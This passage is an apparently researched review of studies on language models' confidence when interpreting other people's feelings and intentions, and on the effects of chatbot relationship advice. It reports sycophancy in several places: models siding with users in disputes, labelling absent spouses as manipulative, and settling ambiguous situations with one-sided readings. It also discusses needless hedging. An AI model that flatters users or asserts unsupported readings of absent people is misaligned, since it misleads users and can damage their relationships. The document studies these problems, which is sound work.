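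Whether a model appears overconfident can depend on how its confidence is measured. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) reports that six open models assigned an average probability of 92% to 99.8% to their answers to yes-or-no questions about emotions, but were right only 71% to 84% of the time. When the models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, several appeared underconfident. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so the way ratings were converted to probabilities may explain part of this difference.

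*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for questions about beliefs and other mental states in stories. It tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers and returns a probability for each, on 11,117 questions from nine theory-of-mind tests. Jev can't hold a conversation, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

Chung and colleagues looked at the answers to which Jev assigned a probability of at least 90%. If Jev is well calibrated, no more than about 10% of these should be wrong, and it met this standard on seven of the nine tests. On ToMATO, which asks what the characters in role-played conversations think and feel, 1.8% of these high-confidence answers were wrong. On SimpleToM, the test with Mary and the mouldy chips, 34.9% were wrong. Jev gave high-confidence answers to about 47% of the questions in both of these tests, so a user could not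 have predicted the difference in error rates from how often Jev was confident.

Jev got only 59% of all SimpleToM questions right, but the test's difficulty alone doesn't explain the confident mistakes. Jev did equally badly on Hi-ToM, a test of beliefs about beliefs with 15 options per question, yet it gave only 33 of 154 answers there a probability of 90% or more, and all 33 were right. Jev may have been more confident on SimpleToM because a two-sentence story about a can of Pringles looks easier than a long chain of beliefs. The same could happen with a message to a chatbot about a silent friend, which also looks simple.

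People's confidence is also only a partial guide to their accuracy on such questions. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), 20 people answered questions about chains of beliefs in three stories. They were right 25% of the time when their confidence was low and 45% when it was high. More confident people were no more accurate than less confident people, but 20 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

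These few studies, along with Ullman's probabilities for altered stories, are most of the direct evidence on how sure models are about emotions and beliefs. *EmoCaliber* (2025) adds work on emotions in images. Wang and colleagues scored the models against annotators, and Chung and colleagues used the answer keys of existing tests. Sicilia and Alikhani came closest to checking models against people's own reports, using strangers who rated how much they liked each other. There seems to be no large comparison between a current chatbot's stated confidence and what people say they felt.

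### Which answer did the seventeen-year-old write?

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested the confidence of more capable models when they inferred writers' ages from short texts. Age is not a mental state, so the study can't show how well models judge feelings. It does show whether their confidence in an inference about a writer tracks its accuracy, and the correct answers are unusually reliable because the writers' ages were on record.

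Three students answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand on a biology exam. The 17-year-old wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations and that he was unsure whether he was happy. The 28-year-old wrote that happiness comes from within, and the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets to ice hockey. Six models matched the answers to the writers and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

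| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.015 |

The first two columns of figures come from a version with no information about where the texts came from, and the correlations combine four versions. For five of the six models, stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether the model was right. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly, and it was underconfident overall.

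GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was unrelated to whether a particular answer was right, even though its mean confidence was within a point or so of its accuracy. The averages made it look extremely well calibrated, but keeping only its most confident answers would not have given a user a more accurate set.

Lee chose the texts because they contradict stereotypes about age. If formal writing usually comes from older people, a model that relies on this pattern will be confident and wrong about these texts, even if its confidence tracks its accuracy on ordinary ones. With only three texts, the correlations may depend heavily on which ones happened to be easy for a model. The study is good evidence that a model's confidence can be badly misleading when a person doesn't fit the stereotype, but it can't show how often that happens. It also has no human scores for comparison.

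Lee also asked the models to divide 100% among the three writers for each text, which lowered GPT-4o's confidence. It had claimed 86% confidence on average when it named one writer, but its divided percentages were so spread out that the favourite can't have received more than about 62% on average. That limit is still well above its 34% accuracy on this version, but it is less misleading than 86%. A user could ask a chatbot to divide 100% among several reasons for a friend's silence, though these studies didn't test that.

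Explaining a mistake well did not indicate good judgement either. After Lee revealed the right answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence.

### Causes found with general questions

Research on why models' stated confidence doesn't match their accuracy mostly uses questions about facts, logic and mathematics. The same causes may apply when a model judges what someone feels, but these studies did not test that.

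One reason models' stated confidence doesn't match their accuracy is that it changes too little with difficulty. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they were 34% confident, but the true probability was 10%. For 20 years, they were 81% confident, and the true probability was 92%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Stated confidence tracked the true probability much more closely in models trained to reason, with a correlation of 0.94, than in the others, with 0.48.

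Models' stated confidence also often does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with people on two-choice general questions. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.57, against 0.71 for people. The probabilities of the models' answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's confidence did, so the models had some useful information that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

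#### More confidence in its own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces part of this overconfidence to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Across six open-weight models, this training and the chat format together raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions by about 5 percentage points but also raised calibration error by 0.158. The training accounted for most of the increase in calibration error.

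The researchers then showed each model the same answer in two ways, as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". The same pattern appeared with mathematics problems and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which stated percentages 11 points higher for answers presented as its own.

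In the main test, the researchers inserted each of the four possible answers in turn as the model's reply, including ones it would never have chosen. Only one answer could be right, so the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. A model might reasonably treat an earlier reply as a sign that it once had grounds for it, but that can't justify totals above 100%.

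This seems to conflict with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. But in this test the user only supplied an answer to check, while someone who writes "I'm sure she's furious" is also asking for agreement.

#### Confidence as willingness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence percentage a model states mainly reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. An earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), found that shifting a model's internal confidence signal changed how often it declined to answer.

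In Kumaran's test, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they rated their confidence. Their ratings still predicted the decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Answer probabilities did not reliably predict the decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

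If a model withholds every answer below, say, 60% confidence, its stated confidence will predict whether it answers very well, even if that confidence is a genuine but imprecise estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. In the four models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the decision to answer or withhold (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). That is hard to explain if stated confidence is only an estimate of accuracy.

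The internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma 4, supports this account. Just after the model answered, and before it was given the second question, its activity predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activity in a direction linked to stated confidence, the decisions changed too.

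On this account, "I'm 80% sure she is hurt" is closer in meaning to "I would stand by this answer" than to "four in five such answers are right". A model can also avoid giving a definite answer even when it evidently rates one as more likely, as GPT-4's caution on the faux pas test showed. Still, users often have no better measure than stated confidence. Many chatbots don't reveal their answer probabilities, and in reasoning models those probabilities did not consistently predict correctness better than stated confidence did.

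### Remedies and their measured effects

The easiest remedy is to show the model its own answer as if the user had written it, then ask how confident it is in that answer. In the main test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, this reduced calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, the reduction was 0.08 to 0.11. A user could try this by opening a new chat, pasting in the account and the suggested explanation, and asking how likely the explanation is to be right, again without giving their own opinion.

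Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after the model has produced them. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. This doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve AUROC. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each confidence score into an estimate of how often answers with that score are right. Researchers fit both methods on questions with known answers.

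Wang and colleagues applied these methods to nine datasets, including the emotion ratings. Platt scaling cut GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 0.53 to 0.03 and its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.16. But most of the corrected confidence scores were close to the model's overall accuracy, so they were little help in deciding which ratings to trust. The problem probably lies in the original confidence scores rather than the fitted curve. If those scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, the best estimate for every answer is close to the average accuracy.

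The researchers prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the differences between answers. But for GPT-5-mini it left a calibration error of 0.26 and a Brier score of 0.25, which is about what a model would score by stating 50% confidence every time. They also tried to improve calibration by training a smaller model on GPT-5-nano's ratings and confidences. This roughly halved calibration error on pleasantness (from 0.24 to 0.12) and control (from 0.45 to 0.22), but reduced it only from 0.49 to 0.33 on excitement.

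Training the model itself can improve separation as well as calibration. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with this reward, where p is its stated confidence:

reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If a model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. After training, calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.50 to 0.17, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 36% would have given a worse Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model had learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

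Any method that fits or trains on known answers carries over the flaws in those answers. If the answers were readers' majority labels, a model would learn to be confident that the person who wrote the post about the dead mother felt joy.

A correction to a model's stated confidence can also fail on a different kind of question. When Jev was most confident, its stated confidence needed no lowering on ToMATO but had to be lowered a lot on SimpleToM, so a correction fitted to either test would be badly wrong on the other. When a user writes about a friend, the message isn't labeled with the test it resembles, so it's hard to know which correction to apply.

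## Situations in which nobody can know the answer

When a user asks a chatbot why a friend has been silent for three days, nobody in the conversation can tell whether the answer is right, because the friend isn't there to ask and the user's account fits several explanations. Without knowing the correct answer, researchers can't measure the chatbot's accuracy or its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They can still check whether the chatbot claims more than the user's account supports.

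*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer, distinguishes questions that would stay unanswerable even with more details from those that merely lack a key detail. The question about the silent friend usually lacks a detail that her calendar might supply, although even she may not know why she hasn't written. According to *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), models were worst at declining to answer underspecified and subjective questions, and they often made up the missing context. Such tests reward a model for declining, but that alone isn't enough help for someone worried about a friend.

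### What a tester can score instead

A tester can look at the range of readings in a reply, the strength of its wording, and whether its advice depends on one reading. A reply that offers a busy week as the only explanation has a narrow range. "She might be hurt" is weaker than "she's probably hurt", and researchers can quantify such differences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list of hedging expressions and the range of confidence each conveys, although language models supplied those ranges. Advice depends on one reading if it would be a mistake under the others.

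A reply can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, for instance by offering five tentative explanations and then telling the user to apologise.

### Four ways to settle an open question

Yuan and colleagues in effect used all three measures to study interpretive closure, which means treating one possible reading as established. They wrote 24 short prompts, six each about early romance, teachers and students, workplace hierarchies, and friends who cross boundaries. They kept a situation only if it supported several readings, nobody could verify the other person's intention at the time, and the readings would lead to different conclusions or actions. In March 2025 they gave each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash.

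Only nine of the 72 replies (12.5%) were judged to have preserved the uncertainty. To qualify, a reply had to say that the question was unresolved, avoid settling on one interpretation, and recommend nothing that assumed one.

In 20 replies, the model developed the narrator's apparent suspicion into a definite story. One prompt described a woman who laughed at everything on a date but left without mentioning a second one. Gemini treated the laughter as decisive and wrote that there was a "strong possibility" that she wanted to meet again. In nine other replies, the model replaced the narrator's story with a different one. When a student seemed to worry that a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude answered that the student was "probably reading too much into it" and offered its own explanation.

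Advice that assumed one interpretation was much more common, appearing in 63 replies. In one prompt, a friend hadn't repaid a debt, and the question was whether the friend had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject. Gemini's reply leaned towards one explanation and recommended a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues counted this advice as closure because it treated the debt as an awkward situation that a conversation could fix.

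Sixty-three replies, largely the same ones as before, used cautious wording but considered only one conclusion. Yuan and colleagues call this "false epistemic signaling". A reply about the silent friend might read, "Maybe she's feeling a little hurt. It seems she needs some space, so it's possibly best to let her come to you." Both sentences are hedged, but both assume that she is hurt. Claude did this most often, in 22 of its 24 replies, although it gave advice that assumed a particular interpretation less often than the other two models. A test that only counted hedges would have overrated Claude.

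#### Telling the story in the first person

Half of the prompts were in the first person ("my supervisor has been cold") and half described someone else's situation. Models developed the narrator's suspicion in 13 of 36 replies to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones. They replaced it with another story in 3 replies to first-person prompts and 6 replies to third-person ones.

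Yuan and colleagues argue from this that closure is broader than sycophancy, since a model that contradicts the narrator can also settle the question too early. That argument is sound whatever the exact numbers are. The evidence that first-person narration itself makes models more agreeable is weaker. With so few replies, the difference between 13 and 7 could easily be chance, and all of it came from the prompts about teachers and friendships. In the romance and workplace prompts combined, models developed the suspicion slightly more often when the story was in the third person (seven replies versus six).

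### How much the 12.5% can bear

Yuan and colleagues present their study as exploratory and do not claim to estimate how common closure is. They collected one reply to each prompt from each model. The first author, whose own experiences inspired the prompts, also coded the replies, and no second coder independently checked the coding. The team has published the replies, so anyone can repeat the coding.

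The published counts also contradict each other. Gemini gave advice that assumed a particular interpretation in all 24 of its replies and GPT-4o did so in 23, while Claude hedged around a single conclusion in 22. At least 69 replies therefore showed some form of closure, so at most three preserved uncertainty, not the nine reported. The lower number would strengthen the main finding, but the contradiction is a reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

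A more serious problem is that the standard was very strict. "A strong possibility" and "probably" express likelihood. Laughing all evening is some evidence of interest, and a model that says so is not necessarily overconfident. A standard that penalises every preference for one reading would also penalise correct judgements about which reading is more likely.

Advice to talk to the person is an even clearer case. A gentle reminder about the debt is sensible if the friend forgot it, and also if he is avoiding it. Asking is also the surest way to get new information, as the couples who questioned each other showed. The useful distinction is between advice that works under every likely reading and advice that works under only one. These are three things the user could do about his silent friend:

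| Advice | If she is busy | If she is hurt | If she forgot to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise for upsetting her | Puzzles her | Helps, if he knows what he did | Puzzles her |
| Wait for her to write | Works | May look like indifference | The silence continues |
| Ask if she is still free on Saturday | Easy to answer | Gives her an opening | Reminds her |

Asking can be risky. In *TwIPS* (2024), eight autistic people tried a tool that explains the tone of messages. Three said they preferred to ask a sender what he meant, but another feared that asking by text whether someone was being passive-aggressive would make things worse if he wasn't. An employee who asks a cold supervisor what is wrong may also be taking a risk. So "talk to them" is not always safe advice, but Yuan and colleagues' coding still probably made the models look worse than they were.

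However, the test's instructions told the models that they were helping someone interpret an *ambiguous* situation. Ordinary users seldom give such a warning, and closure may be more common without it.

### Asking again with no new evidence

Fong and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on MentalLoom, a much larger set of 604 short first-person accounts written by two language models. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, selected accounts in which the other person's behaviour naturally fits both a negative attitude to the narrator and a friendly or neutral one. In one account, Alex hands the narrator two concert tickets, suggests going together on Saturday, smiles briefly, then goes back to his phone.

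The models answered four scripted messages about each account. The first asked for as many plausible explanations as possible. In the second, the narrator said they kept replaying the event and asked what the model thought explained it. In the third, the narrator was still unsettled and repeated the question. In the fourth, they said they needed a clear answer before they could stop thinking about it. The last three messages added no facts about the event.

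GLM-5.3-Flash labelled every explanation as possible, likely or highly certain. Its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists who checked a sample of replies (kappa 0.82 across the categories it used). The table gives the average across the eight models when the narrator disclosed nothing about their mental health.

| What the narrator asked | Possible | Likely | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
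| List plausible explanations | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| What do you think explains it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| The same, still unsettled | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| The same, needing a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Fong and colleagues conclude that models can become more committed to an interpretation without new evidence. The first and last rows support this, although almost all of the change was from "possible" to "likely", and strong certainty barely changed. They also report that the models' answers were less certain when the models saw only the last message than when they saw the full dialogue.

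But the wording of the question seems to have mattered more than repetition. The largest change came at the second message, when the narrator asked for the model's opinion instead of a list. Repeating the question then made the models more tentative, and the share of "likely" explanations stayed below its earlier level even when the narrator demanded a clear answer. When someone asks what you think, it is reasonable to say which explanation seems most likely, so some of this commitment isn't overconfidence.

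Models also varied widely around these averages. In the final reply, DeepSeek-V3.1 presented 6% of its explanations as mere possibilities and 18% as highly certain, while Mistral Small still presented 95% as possibilities.

#### Bad news about Alex, good news about the narrator

In two other versions of each conversation, the narrator opened by describing symptoms of depression or social anxiety. Fong and colleagues then looked separately at what an explanation attributed to the other person and what it implied about the narrator. "Alex was stressed" attributes something negative to Alex but implies nothing bad about the narrator, while "Alex resents you" is negative about both.

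| | No disclosure | Depression | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative explanations, first reply | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| Negative explanations, last reply | 28% | 32% | 24% |
| Favourable to the narrator, first reply | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Favourable to the narrator, last reply | 37% | 41% | 45% |

When the narrator mentioned depression, replies were more likely to say that Alex was unhappy or under strain, but also slightly more likely to say that Alex liked the narrator. Favourable interpretations roughly doubled by the last reply in every version. The share of replies that acknowledged the narrator's feelings also rose, from almost none to 66% even when the narrator didn't mention depression.

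These changes are hard to justify, since Alex behaved the same way throughout. People with depressive symptoms tend to interpret ambiguous events negatively, and a good listener may correct for this, but the narrators in MentalLoom described only what they saw and heard, so there was no interpretation to correct. Fong and colleagues suggest that the models respond to a perceived need for reassurance.

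Personal details can change a model's advice as well as its interpretation. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) gave six models dilemmas with and without a statement that the user was autistic. On average, the statement made them about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended this 74% of the time with the statement and 16% without it. Some autistic people who saw such results valued the protection from burnout, while others felt the model was holding them back.

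#### A score for favourable certainty

Fong and colleagues combine the direction and strength of these readings in one score, which they call certainty-weighted interpretive valence:

score = (v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₙcₙ) / n

Here n is the number of explanations in the reply. For each explanation, v is 1 if it is favourable to the narrator, −1 if it is unfavourable and 0 if it is neutral. The weight c is 1/3 for a possible explanation, 2/3 for a likely one and 1 for a highly certain one.

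A reply might give three explanations for Alex's invitation: he probably enjoys the narrator's company (1 × 2/3), he might have asked only out of duty (−1 × 1/3), or he may have been tired (0 × 1/3). The reply's score is the average, (2/3 − 1/3 + 0) / 3, or about 11%. If the model writes "clearly" instead of "probably", the score doubles to about 22%, even though the explanations are the same.

Without a disclosure, the average score rose from 3.8% in the first reply to 17.7% in the last. It rose from 4.9% to 20.0% after a disclosure of depression and from 5.2% to 23.4% after a disclosure of social anxiety. The score detects growing reassurance well, but it misses certainty about neutral explanations. "He was definitely tired" and "he may have been tired" both score zero, even though only the first expresses certainty.

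### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yuan and colleagues found closure in nearly every reply, while the first replies in MentalLoom consisted almost entirely of possibilities. Much of the difference comes from the questions. MentalLoom first asked for a list, which invites tentative wording. Yuan and colleagues asked questions people naturally ask, such as "What does that tell you?" or "Am I overthinking this?" When MentalLoom's narrator asked a similar question, the replies presented nearly half of the explanations as likely or highly certain.

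The researchers also counted different things. Fong and colleagues labelled individual explanations and left out separate advice, which was one of the two most common forms of closure in Yuan and colleagues' study. If a reply says the friend might be busy, hurt or forgetful and then tells the user to apologise, Fong and colleagues would record three tentative explanations, while Yuan and colleagues would record closure. Both descriptions are accurate, but the user is more likely to act on the advice than on the list of explanations.

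Asking for several explanations therefore gets a more open answer, at least at first, but MentalLoom's models began to favour one explanation just after listing several. The two studies also tested different models, and neither included the leading models of late 2026. Neither study asked people the same questions, so they can't show whether a chatbot settles these questions more readily than a person would.

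### When caution makes an answer less useful

Some researchers worry that models are too hesitant. In November 2023, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three story tests in English and German (*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, 2026). On two of the tests, they counted the answers with an uncertainty marker such as "maybe" or "probably". On the faux pas test, between 30% and 42% of answers contained a marker, even though the researchers had tried to make the models give only the most likely answer. On a test about why characters say what they say, GPT-4 used markers in almost 30% of its answers, compared with about 6% for people in an earlier study.

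Holl-Etten and colleagues argue that hedging could make the models less useful to autistic people, who would have to decide for themselves whether a hedged explanation was right. This concern is reasonable for stories with a known answer. GPT-4 scored 92% on the faux pas test, so many of its hedges were probably unnecessary. It also hedged more than GPT-3.5 but scored higher, so more hedging did not indicate worse answers.

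The concern applies less well to a silent friend, because here the uncertainty is real. Counting hedging words also doesn't show whether an answer is unclear, since "she probably forgot" still gives the reader one explanation. Holl-Etten and colleagues would count "Maybe she's hurt, so apologise" as hedged, while Yuan and colleagues would count it as closed. No autistic people took part in the study, which calls for research on whether they find such answers helpful.

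In interviews for *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, some of the 11 autistic adults wanted chatbots to give direct, concise and specific advice. But participants also saw value in comparing several responses, and some were wary of taking a single one at face value. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts for *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* and found autistic users who pasted confusing messages into ChatGPT to find out what the sender meant. They warn that an agreeable model can treat a user's speculation as fact, especially when the user wants a definite answer, although their examples of this are mainly about self-diagnosis.

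*Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (Curry, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links autistic adults' intolerance of uncertainty to anxiety. This is a good reason to help someone resolve a question, but not to make up an answer, since a person who badly needs an answer may also rely on it most. Curry and colleagues would rather have employers prevent the ambiguity by stating their expectations before they judge anyone by them.

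Hedges are most useful on answers that are wrong. In a task unrelated to inferring thoughts or feelings, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only to a model's wrong answers, and people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of correct answers did not change reliably. Nobody can place hedges that precisely in a reply about the silent friend, because nobody knows which explanation is wrong. A model can still mark which parts of its reply come from the user's account and which are guesses.

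### A useful answer that claims no more than it can

Yuan and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that a model should offer several readings without ranking them too early and avoid advice that assumes one of them is correct. A model could take this too literally and give an unhelpful list of equal possibilities. The criteria in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) partly guard against this by favouring uncertain wording that helps people judge how far to rely on an answer, and by penalising formulaic hedging.

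A reply to the user with the silent friend could read:

> You can't tell from three days of silence. I'd guess she's busy, because nothing you've mentioned would have upset her, but she might see it differently. I wouldn't apologise yet. You could send her something easy to answer, like "Are you still free on Saturday?" Has she gone quiet like this before? If so, what happened then would be better evidence than anything else here.

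The reply first states plainly that the user can't know yet. It then favours one explanation and gives the reason, so the user can correct it if he left something out. The suggested message would also work if the friend were hurt or had forgotten to reply. The question at the end is about the kind of fact that could change the guess.

If the user answers with a fact that settles the matter, the model should drop most of its caution. If he comes back on Saturday with the same question and no new facts, it can be more comforting, but it should make the same guess with the same confidence.

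## What happens when people rely on these readings

A wrong reading of a silent friend does harm only if the user believes it or acts on it. Researchers have many examples of chatbots making one-sided judgments about absent people, and a few experiments in which agreeable replies changed how people felt about a quarrel. They know much less about what people did next, and almost nothing about whether chatbots help or hurt people's ability to judge the other person accurately.

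### How often people ask

In March and April 2026, people asked Claude for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, according to Anthropic. About 12% of those conversations, or roughly one in 140 of all conversations, were about relationships.

The share of people who ever ask is probably much higher, because someone who asks about his wife once and about spreadsheets fifty times will usually appear in such a sample under spreadsheets. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that nearly half of US adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI. The figure comes from *Singles in America*, a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, so it may not hold for people in couples.

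In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 young adults in relationships. Of those who had turned to AI after a conflict, 56% had used it to infer the other person's actions or thoughts.

### Verdicts on people who aren't there

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a group of real conversations in which an AI model judged a user's marriage. The model labelled the spouse's behaviour "gaslighting", "manipulation" or "narcissism" and declared the user's perceptions legitimate, from about 15 to more than 200 times per conversation. In another group, the model judged parents and other relatives in similar terms.

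Anthropic found milder versions of this in its own data. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, and sometimes helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back against its view and in 9% of those where the user did not. People pushed back most often when asking about relationships.

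These transcripts are evidence of output that could do harm. They don't record what users did afterwards, and Anthropic says it can't tell from its data whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Some of the spouses may really have been manipulative, and it may have been right to tell some users to leave. But the model had only one side of the story and couldn't tell which cases these were, so its confident wording was a fault in every case. The behaviour also varies between models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

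### Agreeable replies and the wish to make up

In research first posted in October 2025, Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on people. To see how agreeable chatbots are, they gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

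Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum, without knowing the verdict, and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or sided with the voters. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

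| Situation | People | Difference in feeling right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each difference is the average after an agreeable reply minus the average after a critical one. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label reliably affected these ratings. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

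This is good evidence that what a reply says can change what someone intends to do about a quarrel. It is weaker evidence that agreeable chatbots make things worse than no chatbot would, because no group went without AI or got a neutral reply. Some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval.

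In the imagined conflicts, the voters' verdict gives some reason to call the participants' increased confidence a mistake. But no one established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so some participants in the live chats may have had nothing to apologise for.

The experiments mainly measured participants' views of themselves, their intentions and their trust in the AI. They did not test how accurately participants understood the other person in a quarrel, and the researchers did not ask that person what they had thought or felt. Agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which gives a user less reason to question his own reading. But the couples and strangers whom Eyal and colleagues tested became no more accurate when they imagined the other person's point of view, so a critical reply might make a user kinder to his friend without helping him understand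 her better.

#### Against a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. They made the neutral one by using a second request to the model to remove validating language from its replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than those who talked with the neutral one.

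The critical chatbot may therefore have caused much of the gap in the earlier experiments. But blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise. Also, if people interpret neutrality as approval, a neutral chatbot and an agreeable one will have similar effects.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 sessions discussing personal dilemmas with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group used no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people and were no more certain of their own views. This is about the closest the research comes to measuring harm over time, and the effect is small. The researchers had classed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome in advance, so the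 finding needs to be replicated.

Another result from the project may matter more for accuracy. After one conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. If a user feels he has talked enough about his friend's silence, he may not ask her about it, and asking improved accuracy most among couples. Nobody has checked whether the feeling makes people less likely to ask.

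### Evidence that the advice helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding, and the rest served as a control group, which the conflict experiments lacked.

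The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict this result, 82% expected the opposite. With a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, the effect was weaker, but people still did not end up further apart than those who had no chat.

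In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. In tasks that depended on the person's own preferences, confidence rose by 0.12, but there was no way to check whether the choices had improved.

This makes it harder to assume that a flattering adviser must distort judgement, but it probably doesn't apply well to a quarrel. In these tasks, the chatbot could have the full description of the problem and add considerations the person had overlooked. It has plenty of information about investing, but all it has about the silent friend is what the user has typed.

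Chatbots can make people's beliefs about a group more accurate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy while it answered as a typical member of the other party. Their beliefs about that party became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Democrats, who started with larger misperceptions, improved more. This fits the evidence that models forecast group averages well. A user whose sister votes for the other party would learn what such voters tend to think. That is a better starting point than a caricature, but his sister may think something different.

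#### Letting the other person correct the reading

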